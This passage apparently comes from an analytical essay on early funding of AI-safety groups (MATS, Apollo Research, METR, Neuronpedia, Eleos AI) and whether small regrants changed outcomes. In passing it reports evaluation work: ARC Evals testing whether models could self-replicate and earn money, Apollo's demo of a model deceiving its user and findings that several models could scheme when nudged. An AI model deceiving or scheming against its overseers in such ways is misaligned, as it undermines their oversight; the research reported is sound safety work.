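Donors on Manifund contributed later still. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, a page listing projects in that category, shows $290,000 for MATS under an appeal to "support more research scholars". At the average cost per fellow in 2025, this would pay for about five fellows. The sum is less than 1% of the roughly $43 million that Open Philanthropy had committed by May 2025, including extension grants.

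### What the alumni have done

MATS gave its latest figures in a June 2026 recruitment notice to DMANET (2026), a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. MATS says it has had more than 500 researchers so far, who have helped to write over 200 papers with more than 12,300 citations. It also says that, of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. Alumni helped to found Apollo Research, among other organisations.

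All of these figures come from MATS. It has good reason to keep in touch with its alumni, but the successful ones are easier to find and more likely to answer. Its survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, most from recent cohorts. MATS Selection Analysis warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that the programme's effects on them are self-reported.

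The 10% figure counts people rather than organisations, so three alumni who start one group together count three times. It also leaves out startups that have closed, so readers can't use it to work out how often alumni's organisations survive. MATS wants to produce more founders, and its autumn 2026 cohort includes a new track for people who intend to start organisations or build up the field.

Even accurate figures wouldn't show how much of this is due to MATS, because the programme selects people who already want to work on AI safety and have persuaded a mentor that they would be good at it. Many would have entered the field anyway, though perhaps later or with weaker connections. The share due to MATS is the difference between 80% and what the figure would have been for the same people without the programme.

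### Whether the first donation was worth far more than a donation now

Manifund (2026) claims that the earliest gift to MATS has turned out to be worth "orders of magnitude more" than an additional one would be now. This implies that a dollar given in 2021 did at least a hundred times as much good as an extra dollar does now. Manifund uses MATS to argue that donors should judge a fund by how early it gave as well as by which organisations it chose. It raises money for early grants, so it benefits if donors agree.

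A simple calculation does give a number of that size. If MATS would never have existed without the first $195,000, that money works out to $390 for each of 500 researchers. An extra fellow in 2025 cost roughly $59,000, or about 150 times as much.

But this calculation attributes everything the next $43 million bought to the first grant. If MATS had never existed, Open Philanthropy would have spent that money on something else, quite possibly another training programme. The first grant's effect is only the difference between MATS and that alternative. If the alternative would have been 80% as good, the advantage of the first dollar falls from 150 times to 30.

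It also assumes that no one else would have paid. If there was only a one in ten chance that MATS would never have started without Open Philanthropy's grant, the advantage falls again, from 30 times to three. The grant would still deserve some credit for the months it saved in the other nine cases. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how much the answer depends on things nobody has measured.

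There are some reasons to believe Manifund's claim. MATS is still running, so the number of researchers who can be traced back to the first cohort will grow. A marginal donation may also do less than the average cost suggests. The next fellow admitted may be weaker than those already admitted, and if Coefficient Giving would have paid for the place anyway, the donation only saves Coefficient Giving money.

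The LTFF was the obvious alternative funder in 2021, but $195,000 would have been a large grant for it at that time. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports 18 grants worth $982,469 in total, about five times the cost of the first MATS cohort. On the other hand, the LTFF had just begun to accept applications at any time of year, and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the report and mentored Hoogland at MATS, would have been well placed to judge the idea. Within a year the fund gave MATS more than the first cohort had needed. The Future Fund's regrantors also had a great deal of money to give away in 2022.

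If Open Philanthropy had refused, MATS would therefore more likely have started some months later, or with a smaller first cohort, than not started at all. The main uncertainty is what the organisers would have done while they waited. Some might have graduated or taken other jobs, and a planned programme can easily be abandoned when two or three people leave. The first donation probably did more good per dollar than a donation today would, perhaps ten times as much, but the evidence doesn't support a factor of a hundred.

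Even if Manifund is right about the size of the effect, MATS is an awkward example for a small funder to use, because the donor with the extraordinary return would be Open Philanthropy. To fund MATS first, a regrantor would have had to spot the idea before Open Philanthropy, which had been supporting the same Stanford group since January 2021.

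## Apollo Research and METR: how two evaluation groups began

Apollo Research and METR test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and tendencies, often by arrangement with the companies that build them. Neither seems to have begun with a small grant of its own. Apollo had raised about $2 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and SFF before Manifund's regrantors gave it anything, and METR began as a team inside an existing charity.

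### Why evaluation groups are expensive to start

An evaluation group gives an AI model tasks that would expose a dangerous ability and records how far the model gets. ARC Evals, as METR was called before it became independent, described its method on its website. A researcher set the model up so that it could run code on a server and control a browser, then gave it a task such as installing an open-source language model. The model proposed one action at a time. The researcher carried out each safe action and told the model the result, but simulated the result of anything that might cause harm. If the model tried to send an email, for example, a researcher received it and wrote the reply. The team then made small changes to the setup to see whether the model could get past the point where it had failed.

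ARC Evals wanted to know whether a model could survive on a server, earn money and make copies of itself. Apollo Research focused on deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In its launch post, Apollo described its approach as narrow and deep, and ARC Evals' approach as broad and less deep. Apollo planned to break deception down into component abilities and test for them while giving the model a lot of help. It would then withdraw the help step by step to see whether the model still deceived.

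Evaluating AI models requires engineers to build the tests, computing to run them, and access to the newest models, preferably before their release. Apollo Research's 2023 application to Manifund, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, put the cost of each extra researcher or engineer in London at $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, which is more than a typical seed grant.

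Apollo was competing with AI companies for staff. It cited a salary of £250,000 to £420,000, excluding equity, for a software engineer at Anthropic in London. It also noted that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later.

### Who paid Apollo, and in what order

Apollo launched on 29 May 2023 with eight people. It wrote in its launch post that it had enough funding to begin, but was $1.4 million short for its first year and could use $4–6 million more in total. Within a week it had changed its hiring plans and raised the $4–6 million figure to $7–10 million.

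Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. The grant came within weeks of Apollo's launch and was nearly as large as the $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus in two grants for operating expenses.

Apollo at first declined to name its funders publicly. When it applied to Manifund that summer, Austin Chen asked how much it had raised. After checking with its largest funders, Apollo reported about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 in Speculation Grants from SFF, and less than $200,000 from a few others.

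Apollo's starter funding probably came from SFF and the smaller gifts, with Open Philanthropy filling the gap soon after. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, Apollo would have had up to $700,000. Adding the $1.4 million it was short makes $2.1 million, which is close to the total it had when it applied to Manifund. Apollo described that total as enough for about a year with its existing team. This order is only a guess from rounded figures, and some of the Speculation Grants may have arrived after the launch.

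The earliest known grant came in July 2022, before Apollo existed, when the LTFF gave Marius Hobbhahn, now Apollo's chief executive, $30,103 for nine months of AI safety research alongside a PhD in Tübingen. The managers who made the grant also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose write-up *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes.

Manifund's money came in several payments. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced a grant of $310,000, its largest to date. Manifund's payment records list another $15,160 by about December 2023, followed by donations of $4,000 and $10,000. Manifund now reports a total of $335,000 for August to December 2023, slightly more than its records list for those months.

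| When | Funder | Amount | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | LTFF, to Hobbhahn | $30,103 | AI Risk Mitigation Fund |
| By summer 2023 | SFF Speculation Grants | about $500,000 | Apollo Research |
| By summer 2023 | A few unnamed funders | under $200,000 | Apollo Research |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | Open Philanthropy |
| August to December 2023 | Manifund regrantors and donors | about $325,000 | Manifund |

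Manifund supplied 13–14% of this money, not counting the grant to Hobbhahn. Its share of the first year's funding was probably lower, because SFF's main round was still open when Apollo gave its figures. If SFF added another $500,000, for example, Manifund's share would fall to about 11%.

### What the regrantors expected

Apollo asked Manifund for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers or engineers. One would test how models behave, one would work on interpretability, and the third would do either or both. At the time, Apollo had six technical staff and a chief operating officer. It said that no other funder had covered the three posts and that it wanted to fill them by early Q4 2023.

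Tristan Hume gave Apollo $200,000 and Evan Hubinger gave $100,000. They had agreed on the $300,000 total, which Hubinger thought was reasonable for starting operations if other funders also contributed. Hubinger wrote that Apollo's research plan was close to the one he would have designed for a new organisation. He had mentored one of the founders at MATS, as he had with Timaeus, and he disclosed this. Hume pointed to published research by Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, who led Apollo's interpretability work. He also expected a London office to attract good people who would struggle to get an American visa.

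Hubinger's two main worries were that Apollo might hire too quickly and that a small group might not get access to the best models. Without that access, its staff might do more good by working on safety inside an AI company. On hiring, Apollo argued that it had more experiments planned than people to run them, and that it could always pause after one round. It thought growing too slowly was the greater risk, since a round took about three months from advertisement to first day.

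Marcus Abramovitch, the third regrantor, did not understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF didn't fully fund Apollo. He guessed that they were afraid of starting another group that would speed up AI, or were saving their money and leaving room for other donors. Apollo reported that several funders had assumed someone else would fill its funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more.

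Chen argued against giving the full amount, though partly as a devil's advocate. He expected a group with so many admirers to raise money elsewhere, and suggested regrantors might be more useful as the first funders of smaller projects. The three regrantors knew Apollo's founders and their work, but so did Open Philanthropy, which had already given five times as much. Apollo was not the kind of overlooked project that Manifund wants its regrantors to find.

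### What the Manifund money changed

Manifund's $325,000 was a little over half of what Apollo had asked for. Apollo was budgeting about $200,000 per person per year, so the money would pay for about 20 months of one person's work. Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, and Manifund's money could account for one or two of the eight additional people.

A lack of money probably did limit Apollo's hiring. In its first annual review, Apollo Research (2024) reported that some strong candidates had taken jobs in industry because it could not make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries they expected. By then it had seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts, but its leaders were still spending much more time on fundraising than they had planned. Without Manifund, Apollo would probably have hired one or two people later, or gone without them for a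 year, but it would still have existed with most of the same team.

Manifund's money was for both Apollo's evaluation and interpretability research, which had mixed results in the first year. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the person it was working for. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) then hired Apollo to help build tests for deceptive abilities. The interpretability team spent about nine months on a new framework and method, which gave mostly negative results. Apollo concluded that it had tried the method on large models before it was confident enough that the method worked on small ones.

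Hubinger's worry about access turned out to be misplaced. Within a year, OpenAI had let Apollo look for weaknesses in a forthcoming service for customising its models. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

That work changed Apollo's view of how a developer could argue that a model is safe. Apollo tested six leading models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. It concluded that developers could no longer generally rely on the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to scheme, and recommended that they monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models.

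### Apollo becomes a company

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support* describes a second grant, of $2,178,700. In December 2024, Apollo was still looking for large annual philanthropic commitments. It usually had enough money to operate for about nine months.

Apollo had said from the start that it might become a for-profit company, depending partly on how much philanthropic money was available. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. Such a company is for-profit but has a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Apollo explained the move mainly by growing demand for its work, which it did not think it could meet as a non-profit. In 2023, Abramovitch had hoped that Apollo would stay a non-profit and thought that funding in its first few years would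 be pivotal for this.

The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price based on an outside valuation. The non-profit will use its remaining money for its original mission, so the earlier donations didn't simply pass to the new shareholders. Apollo also reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and can prioritise the mission. Daniel Kokotajlo, already an adviser to Apollo, took the first seat.

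Apollo raised money from investors at the same time, in what it called a seed round. This is a venture capital term for an early sale of shares, although Apollo was by then more than two years old. The investment firm 50Y led the round, and Apollo named the other investors but did not publish the amount. Manifund estimates about $20 million, and its claim of a tenfold return on the 2023 grant depends on that estimate. Even if the estimate is right, the sum would be a poor measure of the value of Apollo's safety research, because Apollo raised the money to build products.

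Apollo now has around forty staff, by Manifund's count. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a new San Francisco office with three people and plans for another in Washington. Apollo also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents and blocks unwanted actions. Apollo's research now focuses on whether and how scheming will arise in future models, with evaluations of current models its second priority.

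Apollo Research still tests models for AI companies. Its *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, Apollo described a pilot in which six evaluators would spend four months examining OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of models.

Hobbhahn has also become a Manifund regrantor. Manifund's records list ten grants from him between May 2025 and June 2026, worth about $83,000 in total. Most were for $10,000 or less and supported work on evaluations or deceptive behaviour in AI models.

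### METR's start inside another organisation

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, in 2021. METR began as ARC's evaluation team. Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes ran the team, and Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised it. The small team of employees and contractors worked largely apart from the rest of ARC. METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation, so the work probably began in 2022. The team became a separate charity around the end of 2023, after what METR called its "incubation period at ARC".

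ARC must have paid for the team from its own donations, at least at first. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC had received over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. By Apollo's estimate of costs, this would have paid for one or two technical staff for a year, and ARC also had its own research to fund. Other donors therefore probably paid for much of the evaluation team, but it's unclear who they were. A funder may have given a seed grant for the team through ARC, but none is known.

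Besides money, ARC gave the team experienced advisers and let it hire people without first setting up a charity. The team was also working with both OpenAI and Anthropic while it still described its work as experimental and had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. Christiano's reputation may have helped the team start working with the companies, which a $100,000 grant to an unknown team could not have done.

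Apollo had a fiscal sponsor, the research organisation Rethink Priorities, but this is a much weaker form of support. A fiscal sponsor accepts donations for a new group through the sponsor's charity and usually handles some administration. The group still has to raise its own money and find partners. Apollo expected to leave Rethink Priorities after 6 to 12 months, but announced its departure only after more than two and a half years.

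METR's first large grant came in October 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. The Audacious Project is a group of donors based at TED, the conference organisation, and includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. Most of its 2024 grantees work on other subjects, such as providing school meals and protecting coral reefs.

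METR calls its Audacious Project funding its first "institutional-scale" funding. The team had therefore worked for about two years, first within ARC and then independently, before it received a grant of that size. By then it could show funders its evaluations of leading models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. ARC's early support helped pay for some of the work that METR presented to the Audacious Project.

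METR has since received money from many other funders, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the AI Security Institute and donors who follow SFF's recommendations. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its funders, but its list is incomplete. If Coefficient Giving has given it little or nothing directly, METR is a rare example of a large AI safety group that grew mainly on money from other funders.

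METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. METR's *Why donate?* describes recent work that includes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies could act against their developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising partly limited hiring because pay at AI companies was rising so quickly.

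An evaluation group also has to consider whether its funders might influence its findings. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Barnes wrote earlier that METR would accept donations from some of those companies' employees, within limits, but it now refuses any donation that an employee of a leading AI company makes or directs. That rule would exclude a grant like the one Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, directed to Apollo in 2023.

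Apollo, by contrast, earns money from contracts with AI companies and governments. It has also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build monitors for scheming, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Apollo was one of 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million.

### What each group would have lacked

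The LTFF's $30,103 is better described as Apollo's seed money than Manifund's grant is, because it came first and supported Hobbhahn before he had an organisation. It may also have paid for some of the research that later impressed Hume. However, Hobbhahn already had a PhD place and had published AI safety research, and he worked with Hubinger at MATS. Money for individual researchers was also unusually easy to find in July 2022. Without the stipend, he might have done less safety research or started Apollo somewhat later, but it is unlikely that Apollo depended on it.

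The SFF Speculation Grants may have mattered more. If they were most of the starter funding, they let Apollo's team launch before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. Open Philanthropy awarded its grant within about a month of the launch, so the team probably started only slightly earlier than it otherwise would have. Seeing a team already at work may have made Open Philanthropy's decision easier, but it hasn't published its reasons.

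METR has no known small early funder, so it is more useful to ask how it would have started without ARC. Barnes would have needed a legal entity to operate under, the cooperation of at least one AI company, and money for several salaries. The money was probably the easiest of these to find elsewhere in 2022. But if it had come from the Future Fund, the new group could have lost its main funder within months, when FTX collapsed.

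Cooperation from AI companies was harder to replace, but not impossible. Although Apollo had no host of ARC's standing, it was working with OpenAI within a year. ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic by then, which may have made it easier for Apollo to ask for cooperation. A team trying this alone in 2022 might have spent much longer testing only public models.

Starting inside an existing organisation can therefore serve the same purpose as a seed grant, and can help an evaluation group more than a grant would. It also changes who deserves credit for the new group. A donor who gave to ARC in 2022 because of Christiano's theoretical research may have helped start METR without choosing to. Christiano and his colleagues decided to back the project, as a regrantor would otherwise have done, and used ARC's money and reputation to support it.

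## Neuronpedia, Joseph Bloom and Eleos AI: small grants to individuals

A single researcher or programmer needs far less money than Apollo or METR, which needed several salaries and expensive computing before they could do much. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors paid for weeks or months of work by three individuals. Johnny Lin, a software engineer, got $2,500 for a website called Neuronpedia. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, got $25,000. Robert Long, a philosopher, got $7,200 and about a year later founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Manifund lists all three grants among its best, but the recipients already had good prospects and are now known mainly for things their applications didn't describe.

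### Neuronpedia as a game

In 2023, OpenAI published a method in which GPT-4 guesses what individual neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, respond to. Lin thought people could write better explanations. After three weeks' work, he posted a word-association game on LessWrong. As he explained there, players saw the pieces of text that activated one neuron most strongly, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote their own. The site scored an explanation by using it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each text and comparing the predictions with the real responses.

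Austin Chen gave Lin a retroactive grant of $2,500 from a regranting budget and explained why on the project's Manifund page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Chen felt confident judging web apps and found this one polished, but was much less sure that it would help with AI safety and hoped that a regrantor with technical knowledge would comment. Chen guessed that the finished demo would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. By that estimate, the grant covered at most a quarter of the value of Lin's unpaid work.

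Anton Makiievskyi, who also donates through Manifund, enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would make AI safer. He asked why a model couldn't write the explanations. Lin replied that models already did, but not very well, and that lessons from small models might apply to larger ones. He said he was fairly new to AI, and accepted that single neurons might be the wrong thing to study.

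Chen's grant can't have caused the demo, which already existed. Lin later put his living costs at $5,000 to $7,000 a month, so the grant would have supported him for about two weeks. Soon afterwards the regrantor Joel Becker congratulated Lin on a grant from "EV", and Lin reduced his request on Manifund by $25,000. EV most likely stands for Effective Ventures, the charity that EA Funds then belonged to, although Emergent Ventures, a separate programme, has the same initials. Either way, the EV grant was ten times the size of Chen's and paid for future work. The two grants came so close together that Lin had probably applied for the larger one before he knew about Chen's.

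Chen's money may still have encouraged Lin to continue. Lin had worked at Apple and made an app with more than a million downloads, so he could easily have gone back to ordinary software work.

### Joseph Bloom and sparse autoencoders

Bloom had trained in computational biology, worked as a data scientist for two years, and done about six months of independent AI safety research when Marcus Abramovitch gave him $25,000, half of Abramovitch's budget at the time. Abramovitch relied heavily on the opinion of Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, who had made Bloom his top choice in a pool of applicants and said many people wanted to hire Bloom. Bloom also helped maintain TransformerLens, a popular software package for studying language models. Abramovitch's main doubt was whether Bloom would do better in an existing team, with more mentoring.

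The $25,000 regrant was about half of what Bloom raised. Bloom's payment record also shows $25,000 from Dylan Mavrides and $1,400 in smaller donations. Abramovitch had written that $50,000 would ideally put Bloom at ease for six months. The six months of research that Manifund credits to its regrant therefore cost about twice as much as the regrant.

Bloom had proposed to study trajectory models, hoping to find out how they represent goals. These are transformers that learn to predict an agent's next move from records of earlier moves, in this case in a simple grid world. After several failed attempts, he and Jay Bailey located part of a model's internal representation of the grid and showed that they could change it. He then worked with Matthew Watkins on how language models can spell words that they don't process letter by letter. Bloom did not think either project had helped alignment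 much, and some researchers took the slow progress as a sign that he should change direction. Nanda and both main donors agreed to let him move to sparse autoencoders, which were then new.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers at every layer. In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 numbers. The model needs to keep track of far more than 768 features of the text, so each number contributes to many unrelated features, and looking at the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list, x, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

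x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that stands for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the f values are zero for any given text, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(reconstruction error)² + α × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The error is the distance between x and the sum that replaces it. The other term penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between the two. If α is too low, every text involves too many features for anyone to make sense of. If it is too high, the autoencoder discards information the model needs.

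People can often understand the resulting features. Bloom's examples include one for words that start with M and one for phrases associated with northern England or Scotland. In principle, researchers could use such features to look inside a model for something like deception without relying on what the model writes.

Training an autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 small took about 12 hours at $3 an hour, so a set for all 12 layers cost roughly $430 in computing. Someone working alone could afford that. Bloom wrote his own training software and released a set of autoencoders with about 295,000 features in total, or some 24,600 per layer. The software became SAE Lens, an open-source library that lets other researchers train autoencoders or load published ones.

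In a progress report on Manifund, Bloom acknowledged weaknesses in the method. He compared an autoencoder to a machine that sequences an organism's DNA, prints a copy and puts it back. If the copy is accurate, the organism shouldn't die. But a language model gets worse when researchers replace its internal numbers with the autoencoder's version, so some information has been lost. He also said the penalty on using many features might bias the results, so the dictionary might not match the concepts the model actually uses.

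Abramovitch rated the grant "10/10" after a few months and promised to find Bloom more money if he needed it. Bloom's later career supports that judgement. He worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

Manifund writes that Bloom used its funding for both SAE Lens and Gemma Scope. The timing fits the early version of SAE Lens, which Bloom built during the six months. It fits Gemma Scope less well, because DeepMind released that in mid-2024, and by early that year Bloom already had a Lightspeed grant for another six months.

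Bloom could probably have found other support for the first six months as well. DeepMind had interviewed him and turned him down, but Nanda thought others wanted him. Small grants for this kind of work were also available. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's write-up *Arthur Conmy* describes a grant of $52,000 in July 2023 for six months of interpretability research with Nanda. Bloom raised almost exactly the same amount that month, also for six months. Even Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, sometimes paid individuals, and had once given Nanda himself $70,000 for independent research.

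MATS could also have funded Bloom. He joined the programme under Nanda while his Manifund grant was still running, and wrote that he was not accepting MATS funding. If he had been short of money, he could presumably have taken the stipend and built the same library. The Manifund grant mattered more in the preceding months, when he was working on trajectory models and spelling. Bloom felt that he had developed a lot as a researcher in that time, which may have helped his later work.

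A job might have led Bloom to the same subject, since he expected that DeepMind would have put him on language models if it had hired him. The most likely loss would then have been the public library, because a company can keep its research tools private.

### From game to research tool

Bloom needed a way for people to browse his 295,000 features, and Lin had a website for browsing neurons. Around the beginning of 2024 they put all the features on Neuronpedia, and Lin stopped working on the game to build tools for researchers.

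Neuronpedia now gives each feature a page, called a dashboard, with the texts that activate it most and a short explanation. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 27B model, for example, responds to the language of formal proposals, such as submitting a grant application or setting a deadline. Users can type in their own text to see whether a feature responds. They can also steer the model by turning a feature up or down and watch how the output changes. AI models wrote both explanations displayed for the proposal feature, an approach Makiievskyi had suggested in 2023.

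Each dashboard takes computing power to produce, and most research groups would rather not build their own system for it. Manifund says that DeepMind and Anthropic both use Neuronpedia. Lin released the site's code and four terabytes of data, so anyone can now run a copy (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). Lin and Bloom also worked with Curt Tigges in a group called Decode Research. When the group needed computing power for more dashboards, Nanda and Chen offered support on its Manifund funding page, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. According to Manifund, Nanda also gave $7,000 in August 2025 for SAE Lens and the group's other projects.

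Lin's funding had run out by 9 February 2024. He was paying for the site himself and working more than 70 hours a week when he asked Manifund's donors for $250,000 to cover a year. The application described something close to what Neuronpedia later became, but Lin's payment record shows only the original $2,500. Part of the reason may be that regrantors had little left to give. Abramovitch, for one, had already spent his 2023 budget.

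Other funders filled the gap. Lin had applied to the LTFF and to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants a few days earlier, and both eventually made grants, as did SFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The LTFF's grant is more likely than Chen's to have kept Neuronpedia going, because it came when Lin was using up his savings and it paid for work on the tool that researchers now use, but we don't know how long those savings would have lasted.

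Manifund has also told a simpler version of the story, in which a $2,500 proposal attracted regrantors' attention and later became infrastructure for DeepMind and Anthropic. That version leaves out the $25,000 grant from EV, Lin's own money and the request that Manifund's donors did not fund.

### Robert Long and Eleos AI

Long had a PhD in philosophy from New York University and had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had just finished a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and published a report on AI consciousness. In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, he asked for five weeks' salary to write a research strategy and do more empirical work. Without the grant, he would have spent the time on interviews, magazine articles, and applications for funding and jobs.

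Becker knew about Long's situation because the two had shared a house for a couple of months earlier in 2023. Long thought there was a worrying chance that AI systems would become conscious fairly soon. He had experiments in mind that needed access to the newest models, and he knew people at the companies that made them. But he was busy, and similar people had more or less turned down a similar request a few months before, so he had decided not to ask for access yet. Becker found this "preposterous" and thought that Long should be considering whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

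Becker based the size of the grant on how much time he wanted to free up. He estimated media work and applications at 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over the five weeks, rounded this up to 120 and paid $60 an hour, for a total of $7,200. Other donors gave $4,820 more, so Long met his $12,000 goal.

Becker also wrote that Long didn't need the money "in some sense", and that the grant could change only a fraction of what he did. The grant was partly meant to show future applicants that important work gets paid. Manifund's copy of the application lists no other funding, but Long's payment record suggests that Becker was right about his finances, since Long withdrew $10,000 and left the remaining $2,020 in his Manifund account.

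Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch", meaning it came at a crucial moment. He reported finishing a paper with Ethan Perez of Anthropic, *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). Language models learn from human writing, so they can talk about feelings whether or not they have any. The paper proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that this would also make them more reliable about inner states that nobody can check. Long added that the work had grown into a small research programme, with a further paper on introspection in 2024. He didn't mention Eleos or the research strategy he had planned to write.

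Eleos has since raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, according to Manifund. It also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in what Manifund describes as the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model. A welfare evaluation looks for signs that a model has interests its developer should take into account, such as stable preferences or distress. The evaluator must decide how far to trust the model's reports about itself, which is the problem Long and Perez wrote about. For example, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in her introduction to an interview with Long that Claude sometimes reports feeling lonely between conversations.

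The grant may therefore have helped Eleos indirectly, by giving Long more time for research that it later drew on. But the paper did not depend on the grant. Becker listed the paper among Long's existing projects, and the Center for AI Safety's profile of Long also mentions a paper in progress on introspection and self-report. The grant most likely sped up the paper by a few weeks or improved it.

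The grant's effect on whether Eleos exists is harder to see. Five weeks' pay could not have supported Long for the year before he founded the organisation. If he had found a job in those weeks, he might have been less free to start something new, but the grant only postponed his search. Becker's advice may have mattered more than the money. He had been encouraging Long to do more empirical work since early 2023, and could have suggested a research group without paying for anything.

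Funders were also becoming more interested in the subject. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced fellowships and project grants with Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund. It described the area as long overlooked but attracting growing interest, and noted that 22 of the 123 pages in Claude 4's model card dealt with the model's possible moral status. Someone with Long's record would have had a good chance of raising money then, even without a regrant in 2023.

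### ChinaTalk, an existing publication

Becker also supported ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology that, by contrast, had already been running for years. Jordan Schneider ran it part-time on about $35,000 a year and supported himself mainly by consulting. He told Manifund's regrantors that his only outside funding came from subscriptions and occasional advertisements. Becker and Evan Hubinger gave it $37,000 in total in 2023 and 2024, more than its annual budget.

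Becker was at first puzzled that nobody else had funded ChinaTalk. In Manifund's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he attributed this to donors avoiding China, for political reasons or because they knew too little about it, and to Schneider having only recently begun to look for donations. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, was reportedly enthusiastic but too busy to consider a grant this small. This is unusually direct evidence for small funders' claim that they fill a gap left by larger ones.

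ChinaTalk did roughly what Schneider had proposed, but more slowly. He had asked for $150,000 to give up consulting and hire a full-time researcher, but $37,000 could cover only some of his own time. ChinaTalk later received money from Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and now has five full-time staff. On 27 November 2024, it published a translated interview with the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, about two months before the company became widely known in the West.

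Richardson reports that the newsletter grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 after the first regrant. But in the application, Schneider had given a growth rate of 140% for the previous year. At that rate, the newsletter would have reached 51,000 in less than ten months, but it took more than a year. The increase in subscribers is therefore no evidence that the grant worked, though the slower growth doesn't show that it failed, since growth usually slows as an audience gets larger. Richardson similarly writes that ChinaTalk continued on the strong trajectory it was already on.

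### Choosing well and making a difference

The regrantors' reasons for expecting these people to succeed are also reasons to think they would have succeeded without a regrant. Chen noticed that Lin had a long record of finishing useful apps. Abramovitch knew that other people wanted to hire Bloom, and Becker called Long one of the world's top experts on AI consciousness. Following the advice to fund people rather than projects makes the effect of a regrant even harder to judge, because a person's ability doesn't depend on the grant.

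One regrantor can have almost five times as many successful grantees as another but only a third of the effect. If the first backs ten people who each have a 90% chance of doing well, and the grants raise this to 95%, then on average 9.5 of them will do well, but the grants will be responsible for only 0.5 of those successes. If the second backs ten people who each have a 5% chance, and the grants raise this to 20%, then on average two will do well, and the grants will be responsible for 1.5 of those successes.

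That comparison treats all successes as equal, which favours the second regrantor. If the people with better prospects also do much more valuable work, helping one of them start a few months earlier could be worth more than rescuing a weaker project. Long's grant makes the most sense on this view, since Becker wanted an expert to spend more of his time on the right thing and didn't claim to be rescuing his career.

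There is also some evidence that the choices were not obvious. Chen had little idea whether Neuronpedia would be useful, and Bloom's first two projects did not go especially well. If other funders shared those doubts, they would have been less likely to replace the regrants than the later successes suggest. The Neuronpedia grant, which Chen now calls one of his most prescient, backed a game in which people explained neurons, but the project succeeded after Lin abandoned that idea. Chen correctly judged Lin's ability, the part of the project's success that depended least on the grant.

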